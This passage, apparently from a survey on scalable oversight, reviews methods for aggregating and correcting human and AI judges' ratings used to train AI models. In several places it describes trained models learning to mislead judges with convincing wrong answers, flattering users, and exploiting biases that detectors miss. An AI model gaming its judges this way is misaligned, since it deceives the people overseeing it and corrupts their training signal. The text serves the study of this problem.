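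Developers can look for the best point to stop training by measuring the model's accuracy against trusted answers as the reward rises. If accuracy stops improving, further training is probably teaching the model to please the judges. Reading a few outputs is less reliable because, as Wen and colleagues point out, answers that mislead the judges can mislead developers too.

Without such a test, a developer may not discover the problem until after release. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' approval has led deployed systems to mislead people, but distinguish this from training on the judgments of paid annotators. Flattery is also fairly easy to notice once many people use a model. A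 false answer that convinces nearly everyone would produce fewer complaints, so a developer who relied on complaints to decide when to stop training would probably stop too late.

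## Combining several judgments

A developer who collects several verdicts on the same output has to combine them into one. Majority votes and plain averages reduce random error. An error that most judges share is much harder to correct, because the combined verdict has to differ from what most of them said. Some methods try to correct shared errors by giving more weight to confident or reliable judges, by letting judges talk before they rate, or by asking each judge to predict what the others will say.

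### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the best-known result about majority votes. It applies when an odd number of judges choose between two answers, one of which is correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, the theorem assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of each other. A larger panel's majority is then more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is right less than half of the time, a larger panel's majority is more likely to be wrong, and its chance of being right approaches zero.

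| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

Real judges rarely satisfy the second premise, even if they vote in secret and never meet, because they read the same text, follow the same guidelines and often have similar training. These common causes make them right or wrong together. The encyclopedia therefore also gives a version in which judges err independently on any given item, but their accuracy varies between items. Larger panels are still more reliable if helpful items are at least as common as equally misleading ones. But even a huge panel's accuracy is only about equal to the proportion of items that are not misleading.

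For example, suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on ordinary outputs and 30% of the time on misleading ones, which make up a fifth of the total. One judge is right 62% of the time overall. A panel of 101 is right about nearly every ordinary output and almost no misleading ones, so it scores 80%. The panel is more accurate on average but does worse on the misleading outputs, where one judge is right 30% of the time.

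Training on the panel's verdicts could eliminate even its average advantage over a single judge, because such training favours outputs that mislead judges. If misleading outputs rose to 60% of the total, a single judge would be right 46% of the time and the panel 40%.

Experience and money don't necessarily correct a crowd's bias. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had American football fans bet real money throughout a season against point spreads, which require the favourite to win by a certain margin. The spreads were set to put favourites at a disadvantage. The fans still bet mostly on favourites, even when they knew this, and the bias grew as the season went on. When fans estimated the winning margin instead of choosing a side, their predictions were unbiased, so changing the question removed an error that a larger crowd would have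 kept.

### How correlation limits an average

Scores behave in much the same way as votes. When the errors of any two judges correlate at *r*, averaging shrinks only the part of each error that is private to one judge:

variance of the average = *r* × *s*² + (1 − *r*) × *s*²/*n*

Here *s*² is the variance of one judge's error, *n* is the number of judges, and *r* is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of the panel's average error cannot fall below *r* × *s*², however large the panel is. Dividing *s*² by the variance of the panel's average error gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. This number is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which never exceeds 1/*r*.

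| Correlation between errors | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.05 are more useful than a hundred whose errors correlate at 0.2, so a developer may gain more from recruiting different kinds of people than from recruiting more of them. The developer can't infer this correlation from how often the judges agree, since they also agree when they are right, so estimating it requires trusted answers.

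### Weighting by confidence

If judges err independently and their confidence is well calibrated, the best way to combine their votes is to weight each one by

log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the judge's probability of being right. A judge who is 60% sure gets a weight of 0.41, and one who is 90% sure gets 2.20. The second judge therefore outweighs five people who are 60% sure of the opposite. This mainly removes noise from people who are guessing.

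Pairs of people seem able to do something similar by talking. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) showed people two brief displays of six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had a slightly different contrast, and each person had to say which display contained it. Partners who disagreed discussed it and gave a joint answer. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes the experiment and reports that the joint decisions were significantly better than the better partner's.

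*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* gives the example of two cricket umpires who disagree about whether the bowler's foot crossed the line. Suppose one thinks the foot was 2 cm over the line and is typically off by 1 cm, while the other thinks it was 3 cm behind and is typically off by 3 cm. Dividing each distance by the umpire's typical error gives a confidence of 2 for the first and 1 for the second. If both report their confidence accurately, they should go with the first umpire's judgment.

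The standard model of such pairs, which *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets out, predicts that

sensitivity of the pair = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how well each member detects small differences. Two equally sensitive people together are 1.41 times as sensitive as either alone. But if one is less than about 41% as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than its better member.

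In the same model, the pair's bias is a weighted average of its members' biases. Opposite biases can cancel, but a shared bias remains in full while the noise shrinks. In the earlier example where judges overrate a confident answer, a single judge prefers the worse answer 57% of the time. A pair combining their impressions this way would prefer it 60% of the time.

When two people judge the same output, a developer could take the more confident person's answer instead of having them discuss it. *Does interaction matter?* found that this works as well as discussion when the two people are about equally reliable. Discussion works better when they aren't, because they learn how far to trust each other's confidence.

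Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, also paired people who had never interacted and took the more confident one's answer on each item. On Bahrami's kind of task, this method reproduced the advantage of pairs. On items that most people got wrong, the method did worse than the better individual. Koriat argues that people feel confident when most others would give the same answer, whether or not it is right. If that holds for judgments of AI outputs, weighting by confidence will strengthen a shared error. Even if the mistaken majority is no more confident than the minority, the weights won't overturn it. When 65 of 100 judges are wrong, the other 35 need an average weight more than 1.86 times as large to outvote them.

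### Weighting by estimated reliability

A developer can also estimate how reliable each judge is and weight the verdicts accordingly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this without trusted answers. The calculation begins by treating the majority verdict on each output as the truth. It then estimates how often each judge passes sound outputs and flawed ones, and uses these rates to work out a new probability that each output is sound:

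odds that it is sound = prior odds × product over judges of [P(verdict if sound) / P(verdict if flawed)]

The new probabilities replace the majority verdicts, and the two steps repeat until the figures settle.

Weighting judgments by each judge's error rates can correct one judge's bias as well as noise. Suppose a harsh judge rejects 90% of flawed outputs but also 50% of sound ones. A rejection multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while an approval multiplies the odds of soundness by 0.5/0.1 = 5. If a judge approves everything, their approvals don't change the odds.

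The method assumes that judges err independently once we know whether the output is sound. A shared error breaks this assumption. In the earlier panel of ten, which marks 80 ordinary answers and 20 wrong but confident ones, the eight typical judges usually accept the confident answers and the two resistant judges usually don't. The table shows the results of a simple version of the method, with one accuracy figure per judge.

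| Judge | Accuracy estimated from agreement | Resulting weight | True accuracy | Weight it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 88% | 1.99 | 76% | 1.15 |
| Resistant | 70% | 0.85 | 86% | 1.82 |

The less accurate judges get more than twice the weight of the more accurate ones, because the accuracy estimates are based only on agreement, and judges who share an error also agree. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because weights calculated from the majority verdicts lead to the same verdicts again.

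Even with the correct weights, this panel would misjudge a typical confident answer, because the judges who are wrong would have a total weight of about 7.7, against 5.1 for those who are right. A single weight per judge can't reflect that someone is good at judging ordinary answers but bad at judging confident ones.

### Discussion before rating

Weights only change how much each judge's existing opinion counts, but discussion can change the opinions. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested this on an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. Each person first worked alone to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on answers to four of the questions, after which everyone answered all eight again alone.

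In the 280 groups with complete records, the average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. A second attempt without discussion improved the average by less than 3%, so extra time to think doesn't explain the gain. The group answers were also less biased than the averages of their members' first answers (*p* = .03), so discussion removed some shared error. Seven simple rules, including taking the group's median or following its most confident member, predicted worse answers than the groups gave. In a repeat with 100 students, participants mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

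Discussion made answers within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups, so independence between groups still matters. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people who had all been in different groups, the error was 26% lower than when several of the people had been in the same group.

Discussion is arithmetically worthwhile if it reduces shared error even slightly. Suppose 100 judges share a bias of 10 points and their individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

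| Arrangement | Shared bias | Bias squared | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 judges rate alone | 10 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 20 groups of five, bias unchanged | 10 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 20 groups of five, bias halved | 5 | 25 | 20 | 45 |

The table pessimistically assumes that each group's answer is as noisy as one person's. Even so, the groups do better than separate judges once discussion lowers the bias from 10 to about 9.

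It isn't clear how often discussion would do this for judgments of AI outputs. The main comparison in Buenos Aires was with the mean of the first answers, which large wrong guesses can distort even though the researchers had removed the most extreme ones. The groups discussed only four questions, and nobody was trying to mislead them. Teams in the Good Judgment Project also had less bias than people forecasting alone, but they worked together for months. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion helps most when members know different things, so judges who have all read only the same answer may have little to tell each other.

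### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to overrule a mistaken majority without trusted answers. Each person answers a question and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most people to say yes. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than people predict and "no" gets more, so the method chooses "no", which is correct.

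Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question that the majority gets right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. They construct idealised versions of the two questions with identical votes and confidences. The average predictions in the table follow from their figures.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
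| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who vote yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who vote no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that uses only votes and confidences must give both questions the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Using the predictions as well makes it possible to distinguish the two questions.

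The proof for two answers assumes ideal respondents who know how people would vote if "yes" were right and if "no" were right, but don't know which is right. An answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong. People who aren't certain predict a number between those two vote counts, so on average they underestimate the votes for the correct answer. The proof also assumes a very large sample in which each answer gets at least some votes.

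Real people come close enough for the method to help. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where the researchers also asked about confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than confidence-weighted voting. Compared with majority voting, it reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and could rarely change the verdict.

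On the art questions, the method reduced a bias that majority voting had made worse. Both professionals and laypeople tended to price works too low, perhaps because they knew that expensive works are rare. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular answer largely removed this bias because it required only about 25% of the votes to classify a work as expensive.

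For example, suppose 70 of 100 judges accept a flawed AI-generated proof and predict that 90% of judges will accept it. The other 30 have found the flaw, think it is easy to miss, and predict that 75% will accept the proof. The average prediction is 85.5%, but only 70% accept, so rejection is the surprisingly popular answer. If nobody finds the flaw, however, the predictions contain no information about it.

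The method also depends on judges predicting each other's votes accurately. If 80% of judges accept a sound proof, but they predicted 85% because they think their colleagues are gullible, the method wrongly rejects the proof. That would be a new systematic error, in the predictions instead of the votes. A model trained on these verdicts might also learn to exploit the method by writing wrong answers that convince more judges than predicted.

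### Tests on judgments of AI outputs

Prelec et al. and Navajas et al. tested their methods on questions of fact, not on AI outputs. AISI lists confidence weighting, pooling and discussion before rating as methods that researchers still need to test in alignment. Confidence weighting could discount particular verdicts that a judge is unsure of, or judges whose confidence is poorly calibrated.

Carro and colleagues provide early evidence from people who had read debates between AI systems. After the experiments, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined each group's verdicts. They then compared groups where most members had started with a true general belief about the subject to those where most had started with a false one.

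| Method | All 72 groups | Majority began with a true belief | Majority began with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.5% | 83.3% | 41.7% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 65.3% | 86.1% | 44.4% |

Weighting by confidence gave the right verdict in 47 groups instead of 45, a difference that could easily be chance. With both methods, the groups with a mistaken majority were right less often than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Their majority vote had been right only 19% of the time before debate, so debate had helped them a great deal, but combining the verdicts didn't correct the remaining error.

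Confidence can also rise when accuracy does not. People who consulted a single AI adviser became more confident (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale), although their accuracy fell slightly. They ended up more confident (73 versus 68) but less accurate than people who had read a debate. A developer who pooled both groups' judgments and weighted them by confidence would give more weight to the less accurate group.

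Discussion produced the same pattern. In one condition, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. The result may differ from the one in Buenos Aires because these people had all just read the same arguments about an unfamiliar subject, whereas people in the Buenos Aires audience could each bring different knowledge to a question about the Eiffel Tower. The groups also chose between two answers, so they couldn't settle on a better one in between.

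In panels of AI judges, discussion mostly led the minority to give in. Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for the majority. Requiring a consensus raised the minority's figure to 54% and lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. Discussion improved accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges with different personas, drawn at random from five models. However, increasing the panel size from three to seven made no significant difference. These results are weak evidence about people, because the researchers assigned the judges' beliefs and varied the models and personas together.

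None of these experiments trained a model on the combined verdicts. A gain of a few points in accuracy could disappear if a model trained on them learned to produce the outputs that still mislead the panel. A more direct test would be to train one model on majority verdicts and another on verdicts from separate discussion groups, then compare how many wrong answers each model's judges accept.

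## Correcting ratings for known errors

Combining verdicts leaves most of the error that judges share. If developers know the size of that error, they can subtract it from the ratings. They can also try to infer what the judges would have said without the error if they know how it arises.

### Subtracting a measured error

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe how to combine many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. They had in mind scientists who use machine learning to predict, for example, the structures of proteins, but the same arithmetic works for cheap ratings and trusted answers:

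corrected estimate = average cheap rating on the large set − average of (cheap rating − trusted answer) on the small set

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's outputs deserve approval. Judges approve 70% of 10,000 outputs. They also approve 70% of another 200 outputs for which the developer has trusted answers, but only 58% of the 200 deserve approval. The judges' approval rate on the 200 is 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 70 − 12 = 58%.

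If the trusted answers are right and the 200 outputs are a random sample of the same kind of output, this estimate has no systematic error, however biased the judges are. The developer doesn't need to know why they err. The price is more random error. With *n* trusted answers and *N* cheap ratings, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (cheap rating − trusted answer)/*n* + variance of cheap ratings/*N*)

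Suppose that in the small set the judges approve 110 of the 116 deserving outputs and 30 of the 84 undeserving ones. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the rating minus the trusted answer is +1 for 30 outputs, −1 for 6 and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.166. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.166/200 + 0.21/10,000), or 5.7 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the small set. A hundred times as many cheap ratings would reduce it only to 5.6 points, while four times as many trusted answers would reduce it to 3.0.

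The developer could also ignore the cheap ratings and use the 200 trusted answers alone, which gives 58% with a margin of 6.8 points. The cheap ratings therefore add only a little precision here. A tuned version of the method gets more out of them:

tuned estimate = average trusted answer + *λ* × (average cheap rating on the large set − average cheap rating on the small set)

Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the cheap ratings, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even when the cheap ratings are biased. The best value in this example is about 0.67, which lowers the margin to 5.3 points. For a margin of 2 points, the developer would need about 1,500 trusted answers with the tuned version, or about 2,300 without cheap ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026)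 comes with software for planning such studies.

With very few trusted answers, the tuned version can do worse than the trusted answers alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the cheap ratings help only if their correlation with the *n* trusted answers is at least 1/√(*n* − 2). That threshold is 0.07 for 200 trusted answers and 0.24 for 20.

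These estimates are all averages, so the correction doesn't identify which outputs in the example are the 1,500 or so, out of 10,000, that were wrongly approved. An average is enough for evaluating a finished model, but training needs a reward for each output, and subtracting 12 points from every score doesn't change the ranking. The developer would have to measure the error separately for different kinds of output. If judges are 20 points too generous to confident answers and 4 points too generous to plain ones, training would exploit the 16-point difference. Estimating that difference from two groups of 100 trusted items roughly doubles the margin of error.

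### Correcting with error rates

An older correction comes from epidemiology, where researchers estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. If judges approve a share *T* of the deserving outputs and a share *F* of the undeserving ones, then

share that deserve approval = (share approved − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

In the example, *T* is 110/116, or 94.8%, and *F* is 30/84, or 35.7%. The corrected share is (70 − 35.7)/(94.8 − 35.7), which is again 58%.

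The denominator, *T* − *F*, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who approves good and bad outputs equally often. The correction assumes that the judge does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. A low *J* still makes the correction unstable, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the measured rates. Here *J* is 0.59, and the margin of error is wider than if the developer had discarded the cheap ratings.

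| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 cheap ratings alone | 70% | 0.9 points |
| 200 trusted answers alone | 58% | 6.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | 58% | 8.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 58% | 5.7 points |
| Tuned version | 58% | 5.3 points |

The older method has the advantage that a developer might be able to reuse it for a new model. If 80% of a second model's outputs deserve approval and the judges' error rates stay the same, the judges will approve 83% of its outputs, and the formula will correctly return 80%. Prediction-powered inference needs new trusted answers for every model, because subtracting the old 12 points here would give 71%.

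### AI judges and biased human labels

Much of the recent work on these corrections treats an AI judge's verdicts as the ratings to be corrected and human labels as the trusted answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in this setting in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction, and that for yes-or-no verdicts its tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

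These guarantees concern the average human label, so if the people who supply the labels share an error, the correction reproduces it. Suppose 50% of the outputs deserve approval, but a confident tone leads people to approve 58% of the labelled ones. The corrected estimate is then 58%, whatever the AI judge's approval rate. If the AI judge wasn't misled by the tone and approved 50%, the correction raises that accurate estimate to 58%.

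Narayanan's crowdworkers gave consistent ratings that barely correlated with the experts', so a developer who corrected an AI judge against the crowdworkers' ratings could easily get quite different results from one who used the experts'.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes using several imperfect measurements when no trustworthy standard exists. The method then has to rely on an assumption about how the measurements' errors relate, instead of on trusted answers. An error the measurements share can violate that assumption, as it does with Dawid and Skene's method.

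### Discounting doubtful judgments

Instead of subtracting an average error, a developer can give less weight to the particular judgments that a bias probably affected. This takes only one change to the standard reward model, a weight *w* on the difference in reward:

probability of preferring *a* to *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w* × (reward of *a* − reward of *b*)))

where *w* measures how reliably judges choose the better answer. Developers normally use one value of *w* for every judgment. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the model for how well an annotator's feedback probably matches the annotator's real preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models put more value on factual accuracy than those from existing methods.

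Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set *w* from the answer the judge chose. Their examples include the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A language model estimates the probability *D* that a bias influenced the choice, and then

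*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (*t* − *D*)))

where *t* is the level of suspicion at which *w* falls to one half and *k* sets how steeply it falls. With *t* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a choice with a 90% chance of bias gets a *w* of 0.02 and one with a 10% chance gets 0.98. At the start of training, each judgment's pull on the reward is proportional to *w*. Three people who fall for the Linda problem therefore pull with a total weight of about 0.05, and one person who resists it pulls with 0.98. Unlike a majority vote, this can let a sound minority win.

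Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases. They simulated the judges by marking the biased answer as preferred in a set proportion of cases. The table shows how often the trained models gave the correct answer. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | Same weight for every label | Less weight for suspected bias |
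|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gains depended on whether the language model could detect the bias. The method improved accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four that the model detected less than 55% of the time.

These are large effects, but no human judge took part, and the biases came from textbooks, so the detector had probably learned about them. The method also relied on some trusted answers, because Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the biases on which the detector was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts for those. Because every pair contained one correct and one biased answer, a detector that could spot the biased one could also have labelled the pair by itself. The comparisons were with fixed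 or random values of *w*, so they don't show how much the simulated human labels contributed.

### Learning how judges err

Discounting a biased judgment discards any information it contains. If every judge makes the same error on some kind of output, discounting all their ratings of it leaves nothing useful. A developer who knows the direction of the error can sometimes do better by adjusting the ratings to offset it.

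In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person who has to move near a dangerous hole, with rewards of different sizes above and below. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from the choice which one they want. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more from this choice than from the rational one.

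The developer usually doesn't know the bias in advance and has to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with simulated people with five kinds of bias. Learning how they planned led to better inferences about what they wanted than assuming they were perfectly rational, or rational apart from random slips. These methods still need a starting point, such as an assumption that people are roughly rational or some tasks for which the developer already knows what people want.

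A learned model of people will also be somewhat wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found in simulations that small mistakes in the model of a person didn't lead to large mistakes about what the person wanted, as long as the model met certain conditions. These results may be too optimistic, because the simulations used ordinary biases, whereas training an AI on the inferred preferences would favour outputs on which the remaining mistakes matter most.

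### Modelling what judges believe

Judges often have sound preferences but are wrong about what the AI did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people watching a video approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting such approval as a rating of what the judges believed they saw. A developer who knows the judges thought the hand had grasped the ball can conclude that they approve of grasping, and reward actual grasping.

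Lang and Forré assume that an output's value is a sum over its features:

true value = Σ (actual strength of feature × value of feature)

judge's rating = Σ (strength the judge believes it has × value of feature)

In a simplified version of one of their examples, a judge rates computer programs that may contain a security vulnerability. The judge gives a score of 1 to a working program with a hidden vulnerability. Because the judge saw only that the program worked, we can infer that working is worth 1, but not what a vulnerability is worth. The judge could even like vulnerabilities. If the judge then gives −3 to a working program with an obvious vulnerability, a vulnerability must be worth −4, and the true value of the earlier program is 1 − 4 = −3.

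The developer can thus correct an error that every judge makes, provided that the judges recognise the same flaw in other outputs. In general, the inference works if the judges' beliefs about the outputs they see cover every possible combination of features. If no judge ever recognises a kind of flaw, the ratings contain no information about how bad it is.

The harder requirement is knowing both what each output contains and what the judges believe it contains. Lang and Forré propose reading each output's real features from the internal activity of a highly capable model. For the judges' beliefs, they suggest prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or training it further to do so. They call this second step the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model can imitate a person in its answers while its internal activity still represents the real features.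 The work is theoretical, and they haven't tested the proposal on real judges.

### Telling a bias from a preference

Modeling judges' errors requires deciding which of their verdicts are wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the verdicts alone are not enough to determine this, however many there are.

A person can be modelled as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't work out the reward function from that alone, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces the same behaviour. For example, a judge who always prefers the longer of two answers may want longer answers, or may want something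 else and be biased towards length.

| What the judge wants | How the judge chooses |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Mistakes length for accuracy |
| Long answers | Picks what they want |
| Short answers | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule |

All four explanations predict the same verdict on every pair, but they imply quite different things about how an AI should write.

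When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour reproduces it when the planner runs, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the last three rows of the table add almost nothing to the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Whatever the true pair is, someone who wanted exactly the opposite and always pursued the opposite of their wants would behave identically, and that explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer.

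The remaining premise is that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than these. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with qualitative arguments. A reasonable explanation has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within the same person. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

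Critics dispute this last premise, arguing that an explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest one available. Perhaps the shortest way to describe everything a person does is to say what they want and how they go about getting it. The degenerate explanations would then contain the reasonable one and be slightly longer. The critics add that a similar argument would show that physicists can't discover the laws of nature, since a "law" that lists everything that happens also fits every observation.

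Armstrong has replied that physicists only need to predict what happens, and that anyone could also predict a person's behaviour perfectly without separating what the person wants from the mistakes they make. Even if the critics are otherwise right, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the true one.

Another reply is that people also say what they want. For example, a judge might admit to having picked the longer answer out of laziness. But that statement is itself behaviour, and someone has to assume it is sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people constantly judge what others want and often agree.

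Correcting judges' errors is still possible under this argument, but every correction rests on an assumption about what counts as an error. That assumption is mild for questions of fact, but not for matters of taste such as tone or length. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks being paternalistic, and they defend it only for biases that psychologists have long studied.

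### When the outputs change

A correction describes how judges err on the outputs the developer used to measure their errors. Training on the judges' verdicts changes the model's outputs and tends to produce more of the kind the judges overrate.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example trains the model, and afterwards 58% of its outputs still deserve approval. The wrong ones have become more convincing, so judges now approve 70% of them instead of 36%. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, this figure rose similarly, from 47% to 70%. The table applies the old corrections to the new outputs.

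| | Deserve approval | Judges approve | Old 12 points subtracted | Old error rates applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Better model, same error rates | 80% | 83% | 71% | 80% |
| More convincing model | 58% | 84% | 72% | 82% |

Both corrections show a large improvement that didn't happen. The error-rate correction does worse because it divides the unexpected approvals by *J*. It also gives nearly the same result for the better model as for the more convincing one, so the developer couldn't tell the two models apart.

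A judge's error rates can differ between the models it marks, even if nobody has trained those models to please it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. The judges' *J* was 0.09 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, but 0.38 and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. When Fiedler used error rates measured on one model to correct the scores of both, the wrong model ranked higher with high confidence in one comparison. The judges' *J* varied much less on mathematics questions. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in *J*, the shared correction gave results further from the truth than the uncorrected scores did.

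Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before reusing any correction. This requires trusted answers for every model, which removes part of the benefit of reusing a correction. Even if the difference in *J* isn't statistically significant, a comparison can still rank two nearly equal models in the wrong order.

Correction is easier when training changes only how often each kind of answer appears. If judges overrate confident answers by 20 points and plain ones by 4, and training raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 90%, the developer can reweight the errors to get the new average, 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 4 = 18.4 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some shifts of this kind. Reweighting doesn't help if the model starts to mislead judges in a way that doesn't appear in any of the old trusted items.

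Models of judges' errors have the same weakness. If a developer trained an AI on Horter and colleagues' corrected reward, the training would favour answers that exploit the biases the detector misses. A model of judges' beliefs could also become inaccurate once the AI produced outputs that people misread in new ways.

The most direct remedy is to draw a new random sample of outputs at intervals during training, get trusted answers for them, and measure the error again. With 200 items each time, the developer would notice a rise in the judges' generosity from 12 to 26 points, but could easily miss a rise of 3 points. The sample also has to include the outputs that are hardest to check. If the developer leaves those out because experts can't agree on them, the measured error may stay small while the judges get worse at rating the outputs left out.

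## Procedures that tolerate a limited share of judge errors

A developer can only correct errors that someone has measured or modelled, and some will be neither. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests designing a debate that stays safe despite such errors. The developer assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, without knowing which ones. The rules of the debate then have to stop false claims from winning, whichever questions the judges get wrong.

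### Why repeating a question isn't enough

The proposal starts from a hypothetical procedure that would take too much work to run. It splits a hard question into smaller questions, splits those again, and finally asks a judge every question at the bottom. Debate is a shortcut that follows only a few paths down this tree of questions. But if the judge's errors would make the full procedure give the wrong answer, a debate that imitates it will usually go wrong too.

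Irving models the judge as a function

*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*

where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of answers, and Δ*Y* is the set of probability distributions over answers. For each question, *H* therefore gives the chance of each answer, because the same person may answer differently on different occasions.

Asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer removes random errors, just as a large panel does. But if the judge usually gets that question wrong, the majority answer will be wrong too. The procedure then has to base its conclusion on answers to different questions. For example, a judge who wrongly thinks a piece of code is correct may still see that it returns the wrong number for a particular input.

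The assumption about errors is

P(*H* is wrong on *x*) ≤ ε, for a question *x* drawn from the distribution *μ*

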